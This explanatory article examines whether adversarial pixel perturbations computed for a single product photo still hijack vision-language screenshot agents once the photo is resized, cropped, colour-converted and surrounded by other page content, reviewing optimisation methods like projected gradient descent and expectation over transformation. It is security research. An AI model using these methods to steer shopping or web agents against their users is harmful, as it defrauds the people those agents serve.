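# Do adversarial perturbations made for a single image still work when the image appears inside a screenshot or web page?

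## The question and the background it needs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an image, computed to alter a model's output. A seller could add one to a product photo before uploading it to an online shop. Human shoppers would not notice the change, but the photo may also be seen by a screenshot agent. This is a program in which a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, reads screenshots of the shop and issues clicks, typing or other actions for a shopper. The seller wants the agent to pick this product whatever the shopper asked for.

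The seller cannot control the rest of the screenshot. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the results pages from two searches for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. The same product photo appeared on both pages, but in a different place and with different products, banners and snippets of text nearby. The photo is an embedded image, meaning the model receives it as part of a larger picture. Does a perturbation that the seller computed for the photo alone still work when the photo is embedded in a screenshot?

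### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any of these numbers may change. With ε = 16/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the whole grid of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change in it. The budget doesn't limit how many values may change, so an attacker normally alters the entire photo slightly. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses 16/255, while Zhang and colleagues allow 32/255.

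The attacker also needs a goal, usually a piece of text that the model should output. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, write the objective as

maximise log π(z | x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original photo, z is the target text, and π(z | x + δ) is the probability that the attacked model outputs z when given the altered photo. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of z is a product with one factor per token. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is easier to optimise.

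Long target texts are harder to produce reliably because every token needs a high probability. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) kept optimising until each token of their target had a probability above 99%. If the model samples its output at random from its probabilities, that threshold guarantees only about a 72% chance of producing the full 33-token target (0.99^33).

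The usual method for solving this problem is projected gradient descent. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient. The attacker runs the altered image through the model and works out, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would make the target text more likely or less likely.
2. Update the image. Each pixel value moves by a small fixed amount in the direction that helps.
3. Clip the result. Any change that has grown larger than ε goes back to ε, and any pixel value outside the valid range goes back inside it.

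The formula for one round is δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ log π(z | x + δ)), −ε, ε), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and α is the step size. Zhang and colleagues take 5,000 steps of 1/255 each. Aichberger and colleagues also round δ to whole numbers after every step, since a screenshot cannot store fractional pixel values.

The method is dependable at the task it was designed for. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) applied it to image classifiers to make the correct label unlikely. For each of five test images, they started it from 100,000 random points within the budget. The final results were close together, so an attacker who runs it once can expect to do about as well as one who runs it many times.

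The optimization accounts only for the input it runs on, because the gradient is computed for specific pixels, at a specific size, next to specific text. If an attacker optimizes a perturbation on a photo alone, the perturbation may still work when the photo appears in a screenshot or web page, but the attacker has not optimized it for that.

The gradient step also requires the model's parameters. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has them and black-box if not. Zhang and colleagues consider white-box attacks realistic because many popular agents run on models whose parameters anyone can download. A black-box attacker often has to compute the perturbation on a stand-in model and hope that it also works on the target. Wu and colleagues did this with four versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text.

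### From pixels to a click

A vision-language model encodes an image before passing it to its language component. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common design with three parts: a vision encoder, a small network that merges the encoder's output, and a language model. *ResVision* (2026) traces the steps in Qwen3.8, a later model in the same line. The encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then applies layers of self-attention, which update the numbers for each square using information from the other squares. The merging network then combines each block of four squares into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. The language model processes these visual tokens together with the text tokens.

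The size of the square varies between models. For Anthropic's Claude models, it is 28 by 28 pixels, according to the company's *Vision* guide for developers. A photo of 200 by 200 pixels sent alone becomes 64 visual tokens, which are the model's entire visual input. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 2,691 tokens. If the photo appears in that screenshot at its original size, its footprint, meaning its share of the screenshot's area, is about 2%.

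The grid of squares also applies to the whole screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide, Claude's image processing adds padding only at the bottom and right edges, so the grid starts at the screenshot's top-left corner, and the photo's position on the page determines where the grid cuts it. On Claude models older than version 4.7, the same screenshot exceeds the size limit and is shrunk to 1456 by 819 pixels before the grid is applied.

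Web agents vary, but Han and colleagues divide the work of a typical one into four stages. First, the agent takes a screenshot and lists the page elements it could act on, each with a label such as a number or letter. The vision-language model then receives the screenshot, the list and the user's request, and writes a response. Next, ordinary software extracts a command from the response, such as a click on element 21, and discards the explanation around it. Finally, the browser carries out the command on the element with that label, the page changes, and the loop starts again.

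Zhang and colleagues write the model's part of the loop as a = M(p, u, s, H), where the action a depends on the developer's standing instructions p, the user's request u, the current screenshot s and the history of earlier actions H. An attacker who can upload a photo controls only a small region of s.

Commercial systems can work without labels. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the model returns a click as pixel coordinates, and the developer's application performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. OpenAI offers a similar tool, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends having the model write short programs to operate the screen.

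This matters for the choice of target text. Suppose the seller optimises for "click element 21", but on the next visit the page gives the seller's product the label 4. A perturbation that works would then make the agent click on somebody else's product. Target text that uses coordinates has the same problem whenever the photo moves.

### Three routes into the model

An uploaded photo can reach an agent's model in three ways. The agent may send the photo by itself to a captioner, a separate model that describes each image in words and passes the text on. If the agent has no captioner, its model receives the photo only inside the screenshot. Some agents use both, so the model gets the screenshot and a caption for each image on it. Wu and colleagues attacked agents that use screenshots without captions and agents that use both, including some whose own model writes the captions.

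Whether a perturbation "still works" means something different in each case. When a photo goes alone to a captioner, the captioner never receives the page layout. The attack succeeds only if the captioner writes the target text and the agent then acts on it. Wu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 80% of captions carry the attacker's message and the agent follows half of those, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. Either 80% or 40% could be taken as the perturbation's success rate. But the agent's decision to obey the caption has little to do with pixels, because by then the attack is a written message that the agent reads like any other text on the page.

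In the strict embedded case, the image appears inside a screenshot and no caption passes the attacker's message to the model. The perturbation has to work even though it fills only a small part of the screenshot, a grid cuts it in unplanned places, and other images, text and layout surround it. It also has to change an action, whereas an attack on a captioner only has to change a description.

Results are hardest to interpret for agents that use both a caption and the screenshot. The caption may describe something that the screenshot does not show, and the model must then rely more on one than the other. If the attack succeeds, the caption alone may be the cause, so the success is weak evidence that the perturbation still works inside the screenshot. The highest success rate that Wu and colleagues report, 67%, comes from an agent of this kind.

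An agent that works from screenshots can also receive an image almost on its own. Anthropic's tool includes a zoom action, which captures one region of the screen at full resolution and returns it as a new image. An agent that zooms in on a product photo receives it larger and with little around it, much as a captioner would. A perturbation that had no effect in the full screenshot could then have one.

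### New pages, new requests and new models

Researchers often write that an attack "generalises" or "transfers". They may mean that it works on an unseen page (one the attacker did not use when computing the perturbation), with a different user request, or on an unseen model (one not used in that computation). Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Aichberger and colleagues perturbed a patch covering about a seventh of the screen and optimised it for one user request and one screenshot. With the same screenshot and twelve other requests, the model produced the attacker's text in 31% to 100% of trials, depending on the target, the setting and how much randomness the model used. With the original request and twelve other screenshots, it never produced that text. Describing this as success on "unseen inputs" would be badly misleading, because the attack worked on unseen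 requests but not on unseen screenshots.

The usual remedy is to optimise for the average effect over many random changes to the image or its setting, a method called expectation over transformation. A perturbation optimised over many pages can still fail on models it was not optimised for. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch jointly for three Llama 3.2 models, using many requests and screenshots, but it failed on a fourth model from that family.

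"Unseen page" means different things in different tests. In the desktop tests of Aichberger and colleagues, the patch stays in the centre of the wallpaper while the icons around it move. In their social media tests, the attacker's post always comes first in the feed. Zhang and colleagues vary both the position of the photo and everything near it. The meaning of "unseen request" varies too. Han and colleagues have a language model reword each request thirty times without changing its goal, which is a milder test than giving the agent a different task.

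In an appendix to their 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wu and colleagues ask when a black-box attack on an image carries over to a screenshot containing that image. Their own black-box attack had become less successful once the agent no longer captioned each image separately. They treat this as a separate hurdle. The perturbation has to carry over from the CLIP models to the attacked model, and also from the photo to a screenshot in which the photo fills less than 5% of the pixels.

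The answer matters because agents acting for users read shops, forums and social networks, which consist largely of material that strangers have uploaded. Anthropic warns that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's own, and OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted. A perturbed photo contains no written instructions for a filter to detect. If perturbations made for single images stop working once a page surrounds them, then success rates measured on single images are a poor guide to the risk for screenshot agents, and attackers have to optimise against whole pages, which is harder. If they keep working, one upload threatens every agent that runs on a susceptible model and scrolls past it. Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a hypothetical success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of computers if such agents become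 as common as chatbots.

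## How resizing, cropping and surrounding content weaken a perturbation

Suppose the seller's photo measures 560 by 560 pixels. The shop's results page shows it as a thumbnail of 140 by 140 pixels, and the agent takes a screenshot of 2048 by 1152 pixels. The agent's model uses one visual token for each square of 28 by 28 pixels. Every figure for this photo is calculated, because the available measurements come from experiments on other images, models and tasks.

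If the model receives the photo alone, the photo's 20 × 20 = 400 tokens are the only image tokens. In the screenshot, the thumbnail fills 5 × 5 = 25 tokens if its edges line up with the grid. The screenshot's total depends on how the model handles sides that are not multiples of 28. *WebInject* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-VL rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 28, which gives 73 × 41 = 2,993 tokens. Anthropic pads the screenshot instead, which gives 74 × 42 = 3,108. In both cases, the thumbnail fills about 0.8% of the screenshot's tokens.

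The seller's perturbation also has far fewer pixel values to change in the thumbnail, which has 58,800, than in the uploaded file, which has 560 × 560 × 3 = 940,800. If a model's output were a weighted sum of pixel values, the largest effect possible within a fixed budget would grow roughly in line with the number of values, so a perturbation in the thumbnail could have about a sixteenth of the effect of one in the full photo. Real models are not that simple, but the estimate shows why a budget of 16/255 allows less in a thumbnail than in a photo that fills the input.

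### Resizing

The browser shrinks the photo by a factor of four, so each thumbnail pixel replaces a block of 4 by 4 original pixels. In the simplest method, the new pixel is the average of the block.

If the perturbation is random noise that moves each value up or down by 16 levels out of 255, independently of its neighbours, averaging a block of 16 pixels cancels most of the changes. The standard deviation, which measures their typical size, falls from 16 levels to 16/√16 = 4. A fine checkerboard vanishes because each block contains eight raised and eight lowered pixels. But a smooth pattern that raises or lowers whole blocks together keeps its full strength of 16 levels.

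More generally, suppose that the changes have size ε and that ρ is the average correlation between two changes in the same block of n pixels. After averaging, their standard deviation is

ε · √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With n = 16, this gives ε/4 for ρ = 0 and ε for ρ = 1. A correlation of only 0.2 keeps half the original strength, or 8/255.

Optimised perturbations are smoother than the noise but finer than the smooth pattern. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same edge or texture and feed the same token, so their gradients tend to agree to some extent. But when an attacker optimises on the full-size photo, a fine pattern that makes the target text more likely is as useful as a coarse one, so gradient descent produces both. The browser then removes much of the fine pattern when it shrinks the photo.

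A perturbation can survive shrinking if the attacker includes the shrinking step in the optimisation. When shrinking averages each block of 16 pixels into one, all 16 affect the thumbnail equally, so they have the same gradient. Each update moves them in the same direction, which makes the perturbation smooth within each block, so averaging doesn't cancel it out.

A pattern that keeps its full strength may still lose its effect when the image is shrunk. Stripes 28 pixels wide in the original become 7 pixels wide in the thumbnail, and one token covers an area that used to fill 16. The encoder may respond quite differently to four narrow stripes inside one token than to wide stripes spread over several.

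Software also resizes images by methods other than plain averaging. Basic bilinear interpolation blends only the four original pixels nearest to each new pixel. At this scale it ignores the other twelve, so independent noise keeps a standard deviation of 8/255. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each block and leaves the noise at 16/255. This may not help the seller, because it discards 15 of every 16 changes, and the remaining changes were optimised to work together with the discarded ones.

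Qwen2.5-VL's rounding adds a second, much smaller resize, from 2048 by 1152 to 2044 by 1148. The sampling points drift by one pixel for every 512 pixels of width, so some new pixels nearly copy an old one, while others blend two neighbours about equally. This blending weakens fine patterns again. How much a thumbnail's perturbation weakens therefore depends partly on where the thumbnail is on the page.

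Rounding the colour values to whole numbers matters less, because it moves each value by at most half a level, which is small compared with surviving noise of four levels. It could still erase a perturbation that averaging had already reduced to less than half a level.

The model provider's rules can shrink the thumbnail further:

| Model and setting | Screenshot after resizing | Thumbnail width | Independent noise left from ±16/255 |
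|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2048 × 1152 | 140 pixels | 4/255 |
| Earlier Claude models | 1456 × 819 | about 100 pixels | 2.8/255 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" or "high" detail | 2048 × 1152 | 140 pixels | 4/255 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 × 288 | 35 pixels | 1/255 |

The screenshot sizes follow from Anthropic's and OpenAI's current documentation, and the noise figures assume plain averaging. OpenAI recommends "original" detail for agents that operate a computer, so the case in the last row should be uncommon. Anthropic's interface rejects oversized screenshots that an agent returns through its computer-use tools, instead of shrinking them. The agent's developer has to shrink them, and the seller probably won't know which method the developer uses.

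Small differences between resizing methods may not matter much if the attacker has planned for resizing. Standard image libraries do not supply gradients, so Wang and colleagues optimised their perturbations through a substitute resizing function. When they tested the perturbations with the ordinary function, the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time. Han and colleagues also replaced the resizing step with one that supplies gradients.

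Wu and colleagues measured the effect of resolution more directly, for their black-box attack through CLIP models. They varied the resolution at which they computed the perturbation and, separately, the resolution at which they showed the image to OpenAI's GPT-4V, and counted how often GPT-4V's caption matched the attacker's text. Perturbations computed at lower resolution worked better. The standard version, computed at 180 pixels, succeeded for 71% of images. The resolution at which GPT-4V received the image made little difference.

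Wu and colleagues explain this result by suggesting that a larger image gives the optimiser more freedom, which it uses to exploit peculiarities of the CLIP models that GPT-4V does not share. This fits the result better than the averaging argument does. A perturbation computed at 180 pixels does have little fine detail to lose, but if lost detail were the main problem, perturbations computed at high resolution should have done better when GPT-4V received them at high resolution. They tested the images alone, so the experiment covers rescaling but not the rest of a page.

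### Cropping and the token grid

Cropping removes part of the perturbation. If the bottom 40 pixels of the thumbnail lie below the edge of the browser window, the screenshot is missing 29% of the perturbed area. A shop may also trim photos before shrinking them. Cutting 10% from each side of the original leaves 448 by 448 pixels, which removes 36% of the perturbed area. The shop then shrinks the rest by a factor of 3.2 instead of 4, which changes the scale of every pattern in the perturbation.

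Han and colleagues describe agents that mark page elements on the screenshot with frames or numbered tags, which can cover part of the image. A tag of 30 by 20 pixels over a corner of the thumbnail would hide about 3% of it. Losing 3% or 36% of the pixels may not weaken the perturbation proportionally, because an optimised perturbation may depend heavily on a few regions.

The token grid can interfere with a perturbation even when every pixel is visible. The thumbnail fills exactly 25 tokens only if both its left and top edges fall on grid lines. If all positions were equally likely, that would happen once in 28 × 28 = 784 times. When neither edge is aligned, the thumbnail touches 6 × 6 = 36 tokens. The inner 16 contain only the photo, and the other 20 also contain some of the surrounding page.

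If the seller optimised the perturbation for an aligned thumbnail and the page then moves the thumbnail ten pixels right and ten down, each token inside the photo combines pixels that used to belong to four different tokens. At most 18 × 18 of its 784 pixels, or 41%, come from any one of them. Scrolling by a few pixels can cause the same kind of shift vertically.

Smaller shifts can also weaken a perturbation. Vision transformers, the usual type of image encoder, begin by computing many weighted sums of the pixel values in each square of the image. Each learned weight applies to one position in the square, so after a shift of one pixel, nearly all pixels are still in the same square but are multiplied by different weights. This may have little impact on a smooth perturbation, but one that matches the weights pixel by pixel can stop working.

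The clearest measurement comes from *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021). The researchers tested two kinds of image classifier on images of 224 by 224 pixels: DeiT, a family of vision transformers that divides each image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and ResNet, an older design that doesn't divide the image this way. They replaced one square with pixels optimised to make the classifier wrong, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. Then they moved the square sideways without optimising it again. The table gives the percentage of images that each model misclassified.

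| Model | Not moved | Moved 1 pixel | Moved 16 pixels | Moved 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 2.5 | 29.2 | 18.2 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| ResNet18 | 39.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet50 | 30.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Moving the square by one pixel weakens the attack on DeiT far more than moving it by sixteen. The token grid is the likely explanation, because the longer move changes the image more but puts the square back in line with the tokens. But even an aligned move cuts the success rate on DeiT-tiny by more than half, and attacks on ResNet, which has no token grid, fail after any move. An optimised square therefore seems to depend on its exact place in the image for other reasons too.

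The same paper shows that an attacker who expects misalignment can largely compensate for it. When Gu and colleagues optimised the square at a random position, it still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, against 61.5% for an aligned square. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) found that squares centred on the point where four tokens meet disturbed a small DeiT model less than aligned squares did, but no test image withstood the attack at either placement. Most of the loss in the table therefore comes from a shift that the optimisation did not include, rather than from misalignment itself.

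One perturbation can work at many positions if it is large enough. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a network to generate a visible square while pasting it at random places on many images, so the square did not need to be aligned. On the classifier ViT-B/16, an 80-pixel square, covering 13% of the image, produced the attacker's chosen label for 97.1% of images. The rate fell to 69.6% at 64 pixels and to 6.7% at 48 pixels, or 5% of the image.

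These experiments tested image classifiers and put no limit on how much the pixels in the squares could change, so their percentages don't apply to the seller's thumbnail. When Gu and colleagues limited the changes in a single aligned square to about 8/255, the share of images that DeiT-tiny misclassified fell from 63.3% to 11.2%.

Some models add a coarser grid of tiles. For GPT-4o and several other models, OpenAI's documentation describes shrinking the screenshot until its shorter side is 768 pixels, then counting the 512-pixel squares needed to cover it. The example screenshot becomes 1365 by 768 pixels and needs six tiles. The thumbnail is then about 93 pixels wide and, if all positions are equally likely, crosses a tile boundary about a quarter of the time. OpenAI presents the tiles as a way to count tokens, but if the model also encodes each tile separately, a boundary crossing the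 thumbnail would split it between two or four inputs, and the model could combine the parts only after encoding them.

### Colour conversion

The colours in a screenshot may also differ from those in the uploaded file. A monitor's colour profile describes how the computer should adjust colours for that screen. Wang and colleagues point out that a screenshot contains the adjusted values, so the same page can give different pixel values on two monitors.

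The WebInject paper compares two ways of attacking five open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2. The first computes the perturbation on a screenshot and then adds it to the pixels of the web page. When the browser displayed the page, the colour profile changed the pixel values, and the agent then took a new screenshot. The success rate was 0.000 for every model. The second method, WebInject, trains a neural network to imitate the colour conversion and optimises the perturbation through it. Its success rates were between 0.963 and 0.975. An attempt counted as successful only if the model returned exactly the click that the attacker had chosen.

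The size of the drop is surprising, because colour profiles usually change colours smoothly. A slightly brighter pixel should stay slightly brighter after conversion, so the perturbation should weaken or shift between colour channels rather than disappear. It may have been fitted so closely to the original pixel values that even a mild conversion broke it. Other differences may also have contributed, because the comparison was between two complete attacks, not between versions of one attack with and without the colour step.

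In WebInject, the attacker controls the whole page, so the perturbation can cover everything the agent receives, and the attacker knows what else is on the page. A seller who perturbs a product photo has neither advantage, so WebInject doesn't show what would happen in that case. It does show that an attacker can handle colour conversion by including it in the optimisation, at least for known monitors. Targeting several monitors at once reduced the success rate only slightly, even though the perturbation then had to fit within the area that all of them display.

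### Competition for attention

Resizing, cropping and colour conversion alter the photo's pixels. The rest of the page can weaken a perturbation even if those pixels are unchanged, because the model combines information from all its tokens.

It does this through attention. Whenever the model updates one token, it gives every token j a score z_j, which measures how relevant j is to the update. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

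α_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The update is then a weighted average of information from all the tokens. If every image token in the example has the same score, the thumbnail's 25 tokens together get 25/2,993 of the weight, or 0.8%. When the photo is the only image, its 400 tokens get all the weight that goes to image tokens, whatever their scores.

A perturbation can try to make up for this by raising the scores of the photo's tokens. If each of them scores s higher than the other 2,968, the thumbnail's share is

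25 · exp(s) / (25 · exp(s) + 2,968)

The photo gets half the attention when exp(s) = 2,968/25 ≈ 119, or s = ln(119) ≈ 4.8. Each photo token then needs about 119 times the weight of an ordinary token. For a 10% share, the lead s would need to be about 2.6. If the page showed the photo at 280 pixels, with 100 tokens, the lead needed for half the attention would fall to 3.4, and at 560 pixels it would be 1.9.

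Assuming equal scores elsewhere probably makes the task look too easy. Prices, buttons and other product photos are likely to score higher than empty background, and the exponential gives high scores disproportionate weight. If the other scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the photo's tokens would need to score about 5.3 above the average. The user's request, the list of page elements and the agent's earlier actions add text tokens that also take up attention.

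However, the perturbation may not need half the attention. Each of a model's many layers has several sets of attention weights, called heads, and strong influence in a few heads might be enough. The image encoder also mixes information between squares before the language model receives them, so traces of the perturbation can reach tokens outside the thumbnail. The figure of 4.8 describes one head under simple assumptions and is not a threshold for success.

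Gu and colleagues provide some evidence that a small area can attract a lot of attention. Their single square is one of 197 tokens in DeiT (196 squares and one extra token used for classification), so it would need a lead of ln(196) ≈ 5.3 to get half the attention weight, which is more than the thumbnail needs. They conclude that an optimised square can get nearly all of the weight. In DeiT-small, however, the square accounted for only about 2% of the gradient towards the correct class, compared with 0.5% of the image's area. Gradients and attention weights are different quantities, but this measurement suggests a more modest effect.

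Their stronger evidence comes from changing the attention mechanism. They divided the attention scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly, and this made the attacks less successful. They also tested a classifier that cuts images into squares but has no attention, and an optimised square fooled it on 31.4% of images, about half the rate for DeiT. Both results suggest that attention helps a small perturbation have a large effect. But these squares were visible and had no limit on how much their pixels could change, whereas the seller has to raise the attention scores with changes of at most 16/255.

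There is less evidence for screenshot agents. Zhang and colleagues show attention maps for two attempts with Chameleon, their method for attacking agents with a perturbed photo. Attention concentrates on the photo in the successful attempt and spreads across the screenshot in the failed one. The maps average the attention weights over all heads in the last layer and over all generated tokens.

Two maps can show only a correlation. The model may have followed the perturbation because it attended to the photo, or it may have attended to the photo because an earlier layer had already selected the attacker's action. The last layer's attention would look much the same in either case. Zhang and colleagues got higher success rates when they added an attention reward to the optimisation, which makes a causal role for attention more plausible.

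Surrounding content also changes the photo's tokens. Inside the encoder, each of the 25 tokens takes in information from the rest of the screenshot, so the same perturbed pixels can produce different tokens when the neighbouring product changes. Gu and colleagues found that squares optimised for one image rarely worked on another, even when aligned with the grid. The seller faces a similar problem each time the shop rearranges its results, although the photo around the perturbation stays the same.

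### Text, rival products and changing labels

A page usually contains text that contradicts the perturbation. If the altered pixels make a model identify a black phone as white, the title next to the photo may still contain the word "black". A model given a screenshot can rely on that title instead of the pixels, which it couldn't do if given the photo alone. In a simplified test with four images on a blank background, Wu and colleagues found that their attack worked less often when text described the original image.

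In another experiment, they added the attacker's instructions to the text of a page. An agent based on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 40% of trials, although every task required it to look at the screenshot. An honest title could similarly influence an agent against the attacker's goal, but the experiment did not test this.

When a page shows rival products, the perturbation gets a click only if it makes the agent prefer this product to every other one. Han and colleagues describe such products as filling interchangeable positions, meaning that they serve the same function, have similar sizes and could all satisfy the same request. If the agent always takes its most probable choice, the perturbed product has to beat only the strongest rival. A longer results page is more likely to contain a strong one, such as a product that matches the request exactly. A perturbation that barely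 wins against three poor matches may therefore lose when the shop adds a good one.

Han and colleagues point out that candidate labels can change whenever the page loads new items, re-sorts them or adjusts its layout. Even a perturbation that reliably produces "click element 21" fails if that label is now on a different product.

Suppose the seller's product is equally likely to have any of four labels. A perturbation that always produces one fixed label would select the right product 25% of the time. With twenty labels, the rate would be 5%. A test that checks only the model's text would give a 100% success rate in both cases.

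To avoid this, the perturbation has to make the model choose the seller's product and then output whatever label that product currently has. This is harder than producing fixed text, because the model must connect the photo with information elsewhere in its input. Some agents print the label on the screenshot near the photo, but others supply it only in a separate list of page elements, which the perturbation cannot change.

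The effect of page changes depends on the attacker's goal. Chameleon's original target was a command to open a particular web address, which stays the same when the page changes. Han and colleagues replaced it with a click on a fixed label to compare Chameleon with their own method. The adapted attack succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases on pages that differed from those used in the optimisation. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to changing labels and partly to difficulty in optimising the long target text. They do not measure the two effects separately, so the low rate does not show that the perturbation had stopped influencing the model.

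## Early experiments with rescaled, cropped and photographed images

Before screenshot agents existed, researchers studied this question with image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of the photo collection ImageNet. From 2015, they tested whether a classifier would still mislabel a perturbed picture after someone cropped it, resized it or photographed a printout of it. The first studies mostly found that it would not, but they used perturbations computed for a single view.

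### Crops and stop signs

One of the earliest experiments is also among the closest to the seller's case. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues cropped ImageNet photos to the labelled object and computed the smallest perturbation that made a classifier misclassify the crop. Then they put the perturbed crop back into the full photo. The table gives the percentage of images for which the correct label was among the classifier's top five predictions.

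| Classifier | Crop, unaltered | Crop, perturbed | Perturbed crop in full photo | Full photo, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.9 | 1.8 | 75.1 | 78.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 89.4 | 2.8 | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| VGG | 91.2 | 3.1 | 78.1 | 85.4 |

The perturbation made nearly every crop fail, but in the full photo it cost only 3 to 7 percentage points.

These were the smallest perturbations that worked, so a slight disturbance could undo them. Luo and colleagues also tried stronger ones, with an average change of about 5 levels out of 255. Accuracy on the crops was 10% to 19%. Putting the crops back into the photos raised it to 48% to 62%, still 25 to 37 points below the accuracy on unaltered photos. The stronger perturbations therefore kept a good part of their effect, although nobody had optimised them for the full photos.

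Luo and colleagues explain the loss with an approximation. Near a given image, the classifier's score for a label behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixel values, so the score after a transformation T splits into two parts:

w · T(x) + w · T(δ)

Here w holds the weights, x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation. The classifier is trained on objects at many sizes and positions, so the first part hardly changes when T moves or rescales the object. The second part shrinks because the classifier has no similar training on perturbations. The researchers concluded that a defender could always pick a crop that the attacker had not planned for. This conclusion assumes that the attacker plans for one crop at a time.

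*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reported that some perturbed images still fooled a classifier after researchers printed them and photographed the printouts with a phone. But the researchers pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, and software warped each photo back into a square of the original size, which undid most of the change in view.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera views a sign from many distances and angles. They perturbed 100 photos of stop signs to hide the signs from YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in an image, then printed the perturbed photos on A4 paper and photographed the prints. With an iterative attack similar to projected gradient descent, 32% of the perturbations stopped working when photographed from 0.5 metres and 86% from 1.5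 metres. They also fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it, and YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs from 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for a perturbation to prevent. The attack also pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including its box coordinates, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that much of this effort was irrelevant. Their evidence on angle comes from one small laboratory test.

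One set of perturbations worked better from farther away. These were computed in a single step against a separate traffic-sign classifier, and they failed 70% of the time at 0.5 metres but only 22% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a coarser pattern. Coarse patterns do survive shrinking better, but that alone doesn't explain why the attack improved with distance.

The paper ends with the question of whether anyone could construct adversarial examples that work under most viewing conditions. It suggests that if no one can, such examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact". According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), some researchers concluded that physical attacks were infeasible.

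### Expectation over transformation

An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, computed each perturbation for many views at once. Their method, expectation over transformation, replaces the single image in the usual objective with an average:

maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(z | t(x + δ)) ], subject to E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x + δ), t(x)) ] < ε

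T is a range of random transformations that the attacker chooses, t is one transformation drawn from it, z is the target label and E is the average over draws. The function d measures how different the altered and original images look after the transformation, so the limit applies to what the classifier receives. In their experiments, Athalye and colleagues used a colour distance that roughly matches human perception as d, and subtracted it as a penalty instead of enforcing a strict limit.

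One round of the optimisation has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations, such as a rotation by 10 degrees with some added noise.
2. Apply each one to the current altered image and compute the probability of the target label.
3. Trace the gradient of each result back through its transformation to the original pixels, and average the gradients.
4. Update the pixels, clip them to the valid range, and draw new transformations for the next round.

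The logarithm penalizes perturbations that work very well in one view and fail in another. Suppose there are only two views. A perturbation that gives the target label a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.001 in the other has an average log-probability of about −3.5. A perturbation that gives it 0.5 in both has a much higher average, about −0.7, even though its highest probability is lower.

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photos, each with a randomly chosen target label. The transformations rescaled the photo by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, shifted its position, changed its brightness and added noise. Across 1,000 new random transformations of each photo, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average.

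They then treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as the transformation and optimised the colours on its surface. For 200 combinations of object and target, the average success rate in simulation was 83.4%. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of photos and identified it correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59% and identified it correctly in 10%.

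These results settled the question that Lu and colleagues had asked, at least for classifiers. Attacks on detectors followed within months. In December 2017, three of the stop-sign researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published a method that fooled the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN across whole video sequences and with physical objects. They report in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that the method needed large perturbations. Other researchers adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

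Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations, and they don't guarantee that it works outside the chosen range. Their flat images always filled a large part of the classifier's input. A shop page that shrinks a photo to a quarter of its width and surrounds it with other products is far outside that range. An attacker can widen the range to include such pages, but it is an open question whether a perturbation of 16/255 would then be enough.

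### Random resizing and cropping as defences

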